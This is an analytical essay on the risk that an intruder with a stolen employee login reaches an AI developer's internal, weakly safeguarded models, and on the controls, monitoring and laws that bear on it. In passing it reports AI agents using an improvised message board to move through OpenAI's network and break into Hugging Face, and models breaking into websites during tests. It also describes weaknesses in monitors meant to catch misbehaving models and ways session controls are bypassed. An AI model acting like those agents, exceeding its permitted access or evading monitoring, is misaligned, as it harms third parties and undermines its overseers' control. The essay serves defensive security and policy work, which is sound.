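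Checks can also still miss a breach, since the monitors are designed to catch misbehaving models and people review only about 50 cases a week. According to the same blog post, the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher estimate of misalignment risk all happened in traffic of which it checked 0.2%. thezvi writes that Anthropic did not notice that its models had broken into real websites during tests until OpenAI's disclosures led it to review old records.

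The objection could become stronger if Anthropic carries out the plan in its safety policy to log all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the logs for problems, including suspicious behaviour by employees. Thezvi describes progress so far as marginal. Such a system might flag a researcher's account if it were suddenly used to ask about a subject the researcher doesn't work on. It would work less well if the intruder's questions resembled the researcher's own.

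### Can the company just end the access?

A developer can limit the harm from a stolen login by cancelling it, which is impossible with stolen weights. Anthropic did this with the contractors' key, containing the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closing the route the same day.

But the contractors had already been able to use Mythos Preview for about two weeks, and Anthropic found out from an outside tip. The total time an intruder has is:

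Time with access = time until the company notices + time until it responds

An instant response would have shortened the two weeks of access by less than half a percent, whereas the company could have shortened it by about 7 percent by noticing a day earlier.

Whether two weeks is long enough depends on the task. Anthropic expects a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, because the work takes that long and problems keep coming up. Two weeks would allow dozens of questions but might end before the laboratory work had produced many problems to ask about. Anthropic isn't confident about this, and accepts that someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help, though it thinks this is less likely.

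Thezvi is more worried about brief access. He argues that a person may be stuck on one or a few steps, and that a single conversation could get them past those. This seems most plausible for people with some training, who can already do most of the work. A beginner would probably have too many gaps to fill in one session.

Cancelling a stolen login is least useful against short tasks, such as writing an exploit for a cyberattack, because the intruder may need the model for only a few minutes and keeps any code it has already written. It is most useful against long biological projects, which are also where public safeguards withhold the most. Cancelling the login therefore reduces the added harm in the worst cases, if the company notices the breach in time.

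### Would full safeguards get in the way of research?

Some safety work cannot be done with every safeguard on. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial measuring how much the model helped people write virology protocols.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the July break-in to its systems. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that the records of the break-in covered more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

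The research benefits are a good reason to keep unrestricted models, but they aren't evidence that the risk is small. A breach can be worse because a model lacks safeguards, even if the company was right to build that model.

The research benefits also don't justify access for everyone. Hugging Face recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model of one's own ready for work that those models reject. The equivalent inside an AI developer would be to give an unrestricted model to the people whose work needs it and an ordinary one to everybody else. If 40 of 2,000 employees test models for dangerous abilities, giving the other 1,960 unrestricted access would add most of the risk and almost none of the research benefit.

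Safeguards often make a model less capable, so some of those 1,960 would still be worse off. An engineer who fixes security flaws might run into false alarms every day. That would be a real inconvenience, but the company could deal with it by exempting only cyber work and leaving the biological classifiers on.

### Fewer exemptions, or classifiers for everyone?

A company could reduce the risk by taking exemptions away from most staff, which makes an intruder less likely to reach an unrestricted model. Alternatively, it could keep the same models available and run classifiers on everyone's traffic, including the researchers', which reduces what an intruder can do after reaching one.

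The table compares the two for a company where all 2,000 accounts can use an unrestricted model but only 40 need to. The figures are based on a guess that classifiers would prevent 80% of the added harm. In the last column, 100 is the added harm if an intruder were certain to reach a model with no safeguards.

| Policy | Chance of reaching the model | Added harm that remains | Expected added harm |
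|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 86% | 100% | 86 |
| Remove 1,960 exemptions | 4% | 100% | 4 |
| Remove 1,960 exemptions, but intruders can move between accounts | 35% | 100% | 35 |
| Classifiers for everyone | 86% | 20% | 17 |

Removing exemptions is better than using classifiers if intruders mostly stay in the account they steal. In that case, classifiers would have to prevent more than 95% of the added harm to do as well. If intruders can often move to an exempt account, classifiers are the better choice, because they only have to prevent about 60% of the added harm.

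The extra computing that classifiers need is unlikely to be the deciding factor in whether to apply them to everyone, since Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* describes it as moderate. More importantly, classifiers for everyone would stop the 40 researchers from doing their work, whereas removing the other exemptions would not affect them. Classifiers also cover only the subjects the developer trained them on, so a helpful-only model behind them would still help with other kinds of harm.

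*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes leaving the dangerous models as they are and protecting them better than the rest. Under this "differential security", any internal model that poses more risk than the company's best public one would get defences strong enough to stop routine operations by leading intelligence agencies. In the model above, cutting the yearly chance of compromise for each of the 40 accounts from 0.1% to 0.01% would lower the chance of losing at least one from 4% to 0.4%. This works best alongside fewer exemptions, because a company would struggle to impose such strict security on 2,000 people.

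The essay also warns that some internal variants may never go through a full evaluation. A company might then fail to protect a dangerous model because it doesn't know the model is dangerous.

### When is the answer yes?

Weaker safeguards make a breach clearly worse when many accounts can use the model, the missing safeguards cover a subject such as biological weapons, and an intruder could go unnoticed for weeks. Anthropic's arrangements for contractors met the first two conditions for eleven months. The contractors' stolen key suggests that an intruder could realistically have gone unnoticed for weeks too.

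Weaker internal safeguards hardly worsen a breach when only a few dozen researchers can use the unrestricted models, through a separate login that an intruder can't reach from other accounts. They also make little difference to ordinary cybercrime, however many accounts are exempt, because the intruder could get similar help from an open-weight model.

Weaker internal safeguards make no difference when the intruder wants the company's code or research ideas, or can copy the weights and retrain the model. They also make no difference if the stolen account gives access only to the model that customers use, with the same refusals and classifiers. Many Anthropic employees may have had only this kind of access in February 2026, although the company's classifiers did not cover all of its internal traffic.

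## What would stop a stolen login from being enough?

A stolen login would be much less useful if the model endpoint also checked which computer the request came from and whether the employee had an approved task that needed the model. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe such controls, but most of the ones Anthropic lists are meant to protect model weights. Outsiders have checked few of either company's claims.

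### Hardware keys

A hardware security key is a small device that an employee plugs in or taps when logging in. It holds a secret that never leaves the device. The website sends a random challenge, the browser passes it to the key along with the site's address, and the key signs a reply that works only for that site. A fake login page has a different address, so it can't collect a reply that works on the real one. One-time codes lack this protection, because an employee can type one into a fake page and a thief can use it straight away.

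Hardware keys stop most phishing, but not an intruder who bypasses the login. A session token copied after an employee has logged in may still work, and Hacktron's researchers got into OpenAI's staff accounts without tricking anyone. The help desk is another weak point, because a caller who persuades the staff there to register a new key then has a valid one. A company can require the employee to appear in person first, but someone who loses a key on a work trip might be locked out for days.

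OpenAI has required outside customers to use hardware keys for its most advanced cyber models since 1 September 2026, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*. This doesn't show what OpenAI requires of its own staff. Forrester warns that customers can't fully automate their use of these models, and a developer would have the same problem with its own automated tests if it required keys from its staff.

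### Sessions that work on only one computer

A company can also make a copied session token useless on any other machine. At login, the employee's laptop creates a secret inside a security chip, and software can't copy it out. The service regularly checks that the laptop still holds the secret. If a thief loads the token on a different computer, the check fails and the session ends. The service can also check that the company manages the laptop and keeps its software up to date.

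Accepting requests only from a staff member's own laptop would stop someone who buys a token from an infostealer log. It wouldn't stop malware that stays on the laptop and sends prompts from there. Allowing only approved software on staff computers makes such malware harder to install, but researchers have to ask before they try a new tool.

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten controls that Anthropic uses to protect its weights. They include hardware keys, device authorisation and rules that reject privileged operations from unapproved network locations. People and programs with privileged cloud access must also prove their identity again every hour.

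If a thief copies a one-hour session at a random moment, it has about 30 minutes left on average, compared with a week for a two-week session. At one exchange a minute, a project of 300 exchanges takes five hours, so the thief would have to steal several one-hour sessions. A program that sends one prompt a second would finish the same project in five minutes. Short sessions are therefore most useful against projects where the thief has to try something in a laboratory before asking the next question.

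### Separate identities for public and internal services

Hacktron reached OpenAI employees' accounts through the company's public help forum, as The Hacker News (2026) also reports. If those employees had used a separate forum identity that wasn't connected to any internal services, taking over the forum would have exposed much less.

Separate identities only work if the company's internal login system rejects any proof of identity from a public service. Employees can also undo the separation, for example by connecting a work code repository to their public account. An infostealer can take both identities if they are used on the same laptop.

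AI developers want employees to use the public version of their tools for real work, because that is how they find faults. A company could give staff public accounts that can't connect to sensitive code, but staff would then need a second login, the tools would be less useful to them, and their work would be a less realistic test of the product.

Anthropic has also retired some shared internal services and now requires internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. This makes it harder for an intruder on one server to impersonate another service. It does little against someone using a real employee's session, since the service that forwards the prompts is genuine.

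### Access for one task, with a colleague's approval

Researchers could request a helpful-only model for a particular task and lose access when the task ends. Many companies instead leave an employee's permissions in place until someone remembers to remove them.

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommends "two-party control" for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying advanced AI. Under this arrangement, nobody has permanent access to the most critical systems. An employee who needs access asks a coworker for it, gives a business reason, and gets it for a limited time. The recommendation seems to cover an endpoint that runs a helpful-only model. But in the controls Anthropic says it uses, two-person approval applies to the weights. Anthropic may also require it for unrestricted endpoints without having said so.

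RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* also recommends role-based limits on who can access a deployed model's weights. A company could apply the same limits to who can send prompts to the model.

Suppose a researcher needs the helpful-only model for five working days out of every 20, and has permission only on those days. A thief who can use the account for an hour has about a 25% chance of finding the permission active. A thief who can wait in the account for ten working days has a much better chance:

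(5 + 10) ÷ 20 = 75%

Temporary permissions therefore protect much better if stolen sessions are short.

An intruder could also request access in the researcher's name, which is the main reason to require a second person's approval. The request might look convincing, because the intruder can probably cite real projects from the researcher's messages. The approver should therefore confirm it with the researcher another way, such as by phone. Approval fails if colleagues accept every request without reading it, or if the intruder also controls the approver's account, which a flaw in a shared login system could allow.

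Approvals would take little time. If 40 researchers each make one request a week and each request takes a colleague five minutes, the company spends a little over three hours a week on approvals. Approving individual prompts would be impractical, since 300 prompts a day from each researcher would mean 12,000 decisions a day. Delays may be a bigger problem than the total time, especially for someone who needs the model at night. A company could allow emergency access without approval and alert the researcher's manager, but intruders would then have a reason to claim an emergency.

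### Classifiers that stay on by default

The approval could also determine which classifiers are turned off. A researcher measuring a model's knowledge of viruses would work with the biological classifiers off and the cyber classifiers on. An intruder who took over the researcher's account to get attack code would still have to get past the cyber classifiers.

For this to work, the server has to look up the exemption in its own record of approvals. If senders can turn off a classifier by adding a flag to their requests, anyone who learns about the flag may do the same. Logging also needs its own switch. The internal-use flag that The Next Web described turned off blocking and logging together, which removed the records most likely to reveal the mistake.

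Anthropic is building controls to prevent accidental use of less protected agents. An intruder with a stolen login would run those agents deliberately, so the controls would stop the intruder only if employees can't override them.

Staff who regularly run into false alarms would need to request exemptions, and the company would need to decide what to check before granting them. When customers ask to use models without certain classifiers, Anthropic checks whether the organisation is legitimate and complies with Anthropic's policies, and how good its information security is. The company could check an internal team's security in a similar way.

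### Narrow rights for suppliers and AI agents

Suppliers' accounts need limits on which models they can use. Hurel and colleagues list stolen credentials and access that lasts longer than it should as separate risks of outside testing. The principles they recommend include time limits and least privilege, which means giving people only the access their job requires.

They also describe three levels of access for outside testers. With black-box access, testers can only send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal data or the ability to retrain it, and white-box access includes the weights. This scale is a poor guide to the risk of stolen access, because a thief who only wants answers from a helpful-only model can get them with a contractor's black-box access, the lowest level.

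A list of permitted models for each contractor would probably have stopped the group that reportedly guessed the location of Mythos Preview. The endpoint would have rejected the contractor's credentials even if the group had the correct address. But someone would have to update the list whenever a supplier's work changed, and a tester could lose days waiting for permission just before a release.

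AI agents and automated tests can't touch a hardware key, so they rely on tokens. In March, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a flaw that could have exposed Codex's GitHub token. OpenAI has fixed the flaw. If a company had given Codex broad permissions, a thief with that token could have moved between the company's repositories. A token that worked for only one repository and expired after a few hours would have been much less useful to the thief.

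A developer could configure a helpful-only endpoint to accept automated prompts only from the test system that needs it, so that a stolen access token would be rejected if used from anywhere else. This fails if the intruder controls the test system.

Agents with narrow permissions are less convenient because they have to stop and ask for approval more often. Giving an agent all of an employee's permissions is easier, but then anyone who takes over the employee's account can use the agent to reach everything the employee can.

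### How much the controls could help together

In the earlier example, an attacker who targets one researcher had a 3.2% chance of success. The table adds device-bound sessions and access that is active a quarter of the time. The last column is for an attacker who instead gets lasting control of the researcher's laptop, which is harder. All figures are illustrative.

| Condition | Copied token, no extra controls | Copied token, with controls | Control of the laptop, with controls |
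|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Session | 40% | 10% | 90% |
| Role | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| Time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Overall | 3.2% | 0.2% | 2.7% |

The two controls make a copied token 16 times less likely to work. But an attacker who controls the researcher's laptop can pass the device check and wait for the researcher to get access, so this route is still nearly as likely to work as a copied token was without the controls. Requiring a colleague's approval doesn't help much, because the researcher's request is genuine. The developer would have to rely on the classifiers that the approval left on, and on noticing that someone else was using the account.

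### Would anyone notice the extra use?

The amount of use alone probably wouldn't reveal a stolen login. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in November that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. An intruder who added $200 would increase that by about 8%. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), and $200 is less than 1% of that.

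Suppose an employee's daily use averages $2,400, with a standard deviation (a measure of day-to-day variation) of $800, and follows a bell curve. An alarm set at $4,000 would go off on about 2.3% of normal days and only about 4% of days when an intruder added $200 of use. Across 2,000 such employees, it would produce about 46 false alarms a day.

Normal use is rising quickly too. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* bases its estimate on the value of researchers' use at list prices. At that rate, an average researcher's use grows by 8% in about three and a half days. An alarm based on last month's figures would go off constantly, while one that adjusted to the trend might miss the intruder's use because it would look like ordinary growth.

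Many dangerous requests would also cost far less than $200. If a model costs $25 per million tokens, 300 exchanges of 2,000 tokens each would cost $15, or 0.6% of the median researcher's daily use.

Alarms based on volume are better suited to catching distillation. At the same price, 150,000 exchanges would cost $7,500. Spread over two days, they would more than double a median researcher's use but add only about 16% to the heaviest user's.

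### Which signals remain?

A company can look at several other signals, each of which can miss an intruder:

| Signal | What might look wrong | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Device | An unfamiliar computer | The intruder controls the employee's own laptop |
| Location | Logins from two distant cities within an hour | The connection appears to come from nearby |
| Hours | Prompts while the employee is asleep | The employee's agents often work overnight |
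| Subject matter | Questions unrelated to the employee's job | The employee studies the same subject |

Combining signals can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose that on a normal day an employee has a 5% chance of using an unfamiliar device, a 10% chance of working unusual hours and a 1% chance of asking about an unusual subject. If these are independent, all three happen together on 0.005% of days:

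0.05 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.00005

With 2,000 employees, that is one false alarm every ten days. In practice, the signals aren't independent, because a researcher at an overseas conference may well use a new device at a strange hour. More importantly, requiring all three signals would miss an intruder who used the employee's own laptop during the day.

The subject of requests is probably the most useful signal, because an intruder can imitate an employee's hours but still has to ask the model for what they want. In this example, an alarm based only on unusual subjects would go off about 20 times a day, which is few enough for a company to review. The alarm works worst for researchers who test models for dangerous abilities, who are also the people most likely to have access to a helpful-only model.

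Granting access for a stated task would help with this problem. If a researcher has permission to test a model's knowledge of viruses, a request for code to break into a hospital's computers doesn't match the task, even though both subjects might be normal for the team. But a thief's request about viruses would still look legitimate.

Looking at many requests together can also reveal a harmful project whose individual prompts seem harmless. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly for this reason. The company has seen attackers use compromised customer accounts and keys against the customers, and caught several of them only by looking across many requests. The same method could help detect the misuse of staff accounts. But a company that kept internal records for only 30 days would lose the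 earliest records of any intrusion that went unnoticed for months.

This kind of monitoring can expose private matters or unfinished ideas in employees' prompts. A company could have software check the prompts and let a person read only those it flags. Even then, exempting some staff for privacy reasons would leave accounts where an intruder was less likely to be noticed.

The monitoring also has to be hard to switch off. According to the same blog post, Anthropic acknowledges simple ways to disable its internal monitoring, and it withheld the details from the public version of its report. An intruder with a staff login might find those details in internal documents.

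### An alert still needs a response

A company can detect strange activity and still let it continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to AI agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided that the agents' test didn't need to stop. Another team had seen an agent using the message board a month earlier. The agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

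The activity came from OpenAI's own models, but staff could misjudge activity from a stolen account in the same way, especially if the account belongs to someone who tests models for hacking ability.

Brockman writes that AI now does the first review of almost all of OpenAI's security alerts, and that the company is connecting more alerts to limited automatic responses. People remain responsible for the decisions with the greatest impact. AI review should make responses faster, but Brockman gives no figures for how often it dismisses a real attack.

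The developer can show the employee the suspicious prompts on a separate device and ask whether they wrote them. A false alarm takes less than a minute of the employee's time, so it's practical to follow up on even fairly weak signals. This won't help if the employee sold the login.

### What revoking access cannot undo

Once a company knows that an intruder is using an account, it has to change the password, end every open session, cancel the access keys and agents' tokens connected to the account, and remove any devices or keys the intruder registered. Missing any of these may leave the intruder a way back in.

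Cancelling a session doesn't always end it immediately. Some services check only that a token is genuine and unexpired, not whether the company has cancelled it. If such tokens last an hour, an intruder may keep access for up to an hour after the cancellation.

Revocation also can't recover the answers the intruder already has. Any working attack code remains usable, and exchanges collected for distillation can still train another model. The intruder may have found other people's credentials or learned who has access to which models, which would help with a second attempt. Agents that the intruder started may keep running if they have their own credentials.

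Good records let the developer repair some of this damage. If the intruder asked for code to exploit a flaw in a hospital's remote-access software, the developer could find the answer in its logs and warn the software's maker, who might fix the flaw before the attack happens.

Revoking access disrupts legitimate work, particularly when a flaw affects everyone. If 2,000 employees each lose ten minutes logging back in, the company loses about 333 hours of work. That loss is worth accepting after a confirmed breach, but it could make staff hesitate to revoke access when the evidence is unclear.

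### What the developers say they do

The table brings together what Anthropic and OpenAI have said about these controls in 2025 and 2026.

| Control | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware keys | Used to protect weights | Required from customers of its most advanced cyber models |
| Device and location checks | Used to protect weights | No specific rule in Brockman's post |
| Separate identities | Internal services verify each other | Restricted what forum logins can do after Hacktron's report |
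| Limited access | Fewer accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data | Least privilege, and AI searches for accounts with too many permissions |
| Second person's approval | Required for access to weights | No specific rule in Brockman's post |
| Classifiers on staff use | Partial coverage, with new controls on agents under construction in August | No specific rule in Brockman's post |
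| Monitoring | Central monitoring that looks for unusual activity | AI review of almost all initial alerts |

Several of Anthropic's controls may also protect the endpoints that staff use, but a list of protections for weights doesn't establish this. For example, an employee who needs a hardware key to reach systems containing weights might need the same key to log in everywhere. Brockman's post describes OpenAI's approach in general terms, so OpenAI may have rules that the post doesn't mention. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may not have the same controls.

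Anthropic says that from early April 2026 it prioritised hardening its defences over other work, including research where necessary. It reports moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and pausing most new features. Some researchers also switched from training models to working on safeguards and security. This is good evidence that Anthropic took the problem seriously, but weaker evidence that a stolen login would now fail.

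### How much have outsiders checked?

Outside reviews have mostly examined other risks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's case that its models are unlikely to cause serious harm by acting against the company's wishes. The three reviewers, who all work with METR, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. They expect different terms for future reviews.

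In a more direct test, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. But the monitoring is designed to catch misbehaving models, so the test can't show how often it would catch a thief using a researcher's account.

Anthropic's own account also omits some of the information outsiders would need to judge the controls. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company redacted caveats on six of its ten listed controls and didn't identify which six. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered several security questions, including which internal systems a compromised model could reach. The answer would also help outsiders judge how far someone could get by hijacking an employee's agent.

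The break-ins by Hacktron and Cathedral are still the most direct outside tests of staff accounts and business systems, but neither group is known to have tested whether a stolen staff session could give access to a helpful-only model. An independent team could try this with a test account and harmless prompts, and check whether the endpoint rejected the session and whether anyone at the company noticed.

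## Do safety frameworks and laws cover stolen access?

Safety frameworks and laws only partly cover stolen access. The EU's code of practice treats unauthorised access to a model as a separate risk from theft, and OpenAI's rules on who may use unreleased models probably apply to a hijacked staff account. But California's law would require a developer to report an outsider's use of an internal model only if the use contributed to a catastrophe, and New York's law is similar.

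The companies' own policies include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The two state laws are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The EU's code for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

The table is about an outsider who uses a staff account to send prompts to an internal model but doesn't take its weights. "By interpretation" means the wording could include this case but doesn't name it.

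| Text | A risk to assess? | A control to maintain? | An incident to report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Expressly, but only as a recommendation to the industry | By interpretation | No |
| OpenAI's governance framework | By interpretation | By interpretation, though the wording is close | Only where a law requires it |
| Google DeepMind's framework | By interpretation | No, its security measures concern weights | No |
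| California's SB 53 | By interpretation | Only if the developer's own framework includes one | Only after a catastrophe |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| EU code of practice | Expressly | Expressly for unreleased models | By interpretation, if the breach is serious |

### Anthropic's policy

For each dangerous ability a model might gain, Anthropic's policy sets out what the company plans to do and what it thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if other developers do not.

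The first threshold is for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". Using a stolen staff login is neither, because an internal tool isn't a product and the intruder doesn't take the weights.

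The wording is broader at higher thresholds. For models that could help a well-funded team develop new weapons, Anthropic recommends protection against "unauthorized access to or modification of models", which expressly includes stolen access. Anthropic mentions stolen weights only as one example.

A stricter standard applies at the threshold for automating AI research, where a developer should be able to argue that even malicious employees with the highest level of access would get little help in causing a catastrophe. The argument must account for "internal tools that are less restricted than product surfaces". Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy that even the chief executive would struggle to get around. Controls that strict should also hinder an outsider with an employee's login.

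All of this is still a recommendation. It would become a commitment only in limited circumstances, for example if Anthropic had built a model this capable and had clear evidence that no competitor would do so soon.

Anthropic's own plan at this threshold includes logging all critical AI development and searching those logs for "concerning behavior by insiders". A thief using an employee's account would look like an insider, so the plan can be read as covering stolen access.

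The risk reports that Anthropic must publish have to cover every model it has released, but they have to cover an internal model only if it poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models did. Unusual skill at biology alone wouldn't require Anthropic to include an unreleased model, though an intruder might want the model for that skill. Anthropic can include such models voluntarily, and its February report assessed a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals.

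### What Anthropic's first policy covered

The original version of the policy, from September 2023, covered stolen access more clearly than the current one. It listed "misuse by internal users (compromised or malicious)" among the risks of deploying a model (Anthropic, 2023). A compromised internal user is an employee whose account someone else controls, or who acts under someone else's influence.

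It also promised controls for models at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), Anthropic's category for models that could substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe. Automated misuse detection would apply to staff as well as customers. Anthropic would keep all internal prompts and answers for at least 30 days and monitor them for harmful use.

Those controls never took effect in that form, because Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, before it had applied the ASL-3 standard to any model. The new version required "a combination of access controls and monitoring" for internal use, but did not explicitly require misuse detection to cover all of it. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its misuse monitoring did not cover all internal traffic, so it was doing less than the 2023 wording would have required.

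In May 2025 Anthropic also narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered "sophisticated insiders" or insiders working for a state (Anthropic, 2026). The company reasoned that the biological threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. It thought employees who could steal the weights didn't change the risk much because there were few of them.

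By the same reasoning, stolen access would be a low priority, because normally only a few people use a stolen login. That is reasonable if the danger comes from many unskilled users, but much less reasonable if one capable group could do serious harm.

### The dispute over Anthropic's security commitment

The narrower standard led to a public dispute. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accused the company of breaking the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) then in force.

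Anthropic's models run in data centres owned by cloud companies, and the post argues that the weights can only be as secure as those companies keep them. Anthropic had committed to withstanding corporate espionage teams, which the post takes to include teams at the cloud companies. Some of those companies also compete with Anthropic in AI, so their executives might have a motive to take the weights and physical access to the machines.

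Much of the argument was about who counts as an insider. The 2025 policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who had lasting access to "systems that process model weights", or who could ask for temporary access to them. Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from its commitment, so it had promised to stop senior staff at a cloud company only if they did not meet this definition.

A member of Anthropic's staff replied that he had understood sophisticated insiders to be people with authorised access to the weights, most of whom he thought worked at Anthropic. He said he didn't know why the policy referred to systems instead. He considered cloud employees with physical access to the machines, but no authorised access to the weights, to be attackers that Anthropic had promised to stop. His impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them, but he said he didn't know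 all the details and the decision wasn't his.

The critic took this as support for the accusation. If cloud executives were in scope, Anthropic had to be able to stop them, and he doubted that it could. He had spoken to 5 to 15 people about the policy, many with some background in security, and none of them had read "insider" the way he took Anthropic to mean it. He estimated that Anthropic's reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, while others had assumed 50 to 100.

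Another participant argued that physical access is not enough. Amazon has designed its cloud hardware so that its own staff cannot read customers' data, and an outside security company found no gaps in the design. The critic answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of breaking such protections.

The dispute did not settle whether Anthropic broke its commitment. The critic's case depends on how well cloud companies can resist their own senior staff, and neither side had tested that. The staff member's reply shows that at least one person at Anthropic thought the policy meant something different from what it said. In 2026 Anthropic replaced the detailed standards for future models with more general arguments about safety, though it still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections.

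Both sides argued about who could copy the weights, and neither considered someone who could only send prompts, because the commitment didn't cover that kind of access. Even if Anthropic was right about every cloud executive, it could still have been vulnerable to someone with a researcher's session token.

The definition of a sophisticated insider also fits stolen access poorly. A server that answers prompts processes model weights, so under a literal reading, anyone who can use a model might count as having access to a system that processes weights, even an employee who has never been able to see a weight file. A policy meant to protect model endpoints would need to distinguish permission to use a model from permission to copy it.

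### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's older, voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, dates from April 2025. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, the policy requires security controls for models with "High" biological or cyber ability, but requires misuse safeguards only when OpenAI deploys those models externally. On that reading, OpenAI could run a helpful-only model for its researchers without classifiers and still follow the framework.

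The exception for models at the "Critical" level may now matter in practice. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was tightening permissions and network access across its research systems and preparing another version of the framework. The changes came after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test, but tighter permissions could also limit an intruder using a stolen login.

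OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements, including California's law and the EU code. Its risk assessment covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and some internal models "with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms". This wording comes from concerns about a model escaping its developer's control. A less obvious reading would include a person who evades monitoring.

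The security section comes closer to covering stolen access. It lists controls on "interface access" to unreleased model parameters (weights). OpenAI restricts this access to authorised staff, regularly reviews who has it, limits how fast they can use it, and monitors them. Interface access seems to mean using a model through a tool rather than handling its weights directly. If so, the control applies to a staff endpoint, and an outsider with a stolen login would be defeating it.

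The wording is unclear in two places. Interface access might mean only the specialised tools researchers use to inspect or retrain a model, not an ordinary chat window. "Unreleased" might exclude a helpful-only version of a model that is already on sale, but it more naturally describes any parameters a company hasn't published for download. On that reading, the control covers most of OpenAI's models.

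OpenAI also has an incident response plan, which uses broader definitions than the law does. Its staff could treat a hijacked account as an incident under that plan without having to tell anyone outside the company. OpenAI reports an incident externally when a law requires it or when it decides that reporting is advisable.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind's framework separates security measures from deployment measures. In the September 2025 version, the security measures are meant to prevent "exfiltration", the removal of model weights from the company. An intruder who only sends prompts doesn't remove any weights. The deployment measures address misuse, but mainly of models that Google offers to others.

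That version also extended Google DeepMind's safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The reviews mainly concern what the models might do or how fast they might advance research, so they would cover a hijacked staff account only if a reviewer interpreted them to include it.

This emphasis on weights is common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found sections on the security of model weights in 11 of the published company policies it compares. A developer that copied the usual structure would probably have detailed rules on protecting weights and much less on who may use a model inside the company.

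### California's SB 53

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from "the internal use of its frontier models". The law gives only one example, a model that gets around oversight, but introduces it with the word "including", so other risks can count too. An intruder's use of an internal model could be one of them, though "internal use" might mean only the company's own use.

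The duty to describe cybersecurity is narrower and concerns securing "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Prompting a model does not modify or transfer its weights, so a developer could satisfy this part of the law without describing who can use its endpoints.

However, SB 53 also makes a developer's own promises enforceable. OpenAI uses its governance framework to comply with the law, so it might be breaking SB 53 if it stopped limiting interface access to authorised staff, even though the law doesn't mention such a control. The same would not be true of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which is voluntary, because Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. Anthropic's summary of that framework mentions protecting model weights and responding to safety incidents, but not the misuse of staff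 accounts.

Developers have to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

| Kind of incident | Would stolen access count? |
|---|---|
| "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" model weights that leads to death or bodily injury | Probably not, because the intruder uses the model without reaching its weights |
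| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | Yes, if the harm is large enough and of the right kind |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No, because a person is directing the model |
| A model that deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that raises catastrophic risk | No |

The law defines a model weight as a numerical parameter, and an intruder who sends prompts and receives only text never sees one. A lawyer could still argue that the intruder has "access" to the weights, since a server uses them to produce every answer. Even if a court agreed, the developer would have to report the access only after somebody had been hurt.

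The result could be different for an intruder who breaks into the server behind an endpoint. The weights are loaded on that machine, so the intruder may have unauthorised access to them without copying anything. If so, the developer's duty to report would depend on how an intruder got in, even if the same model gave the same dangerous answer.

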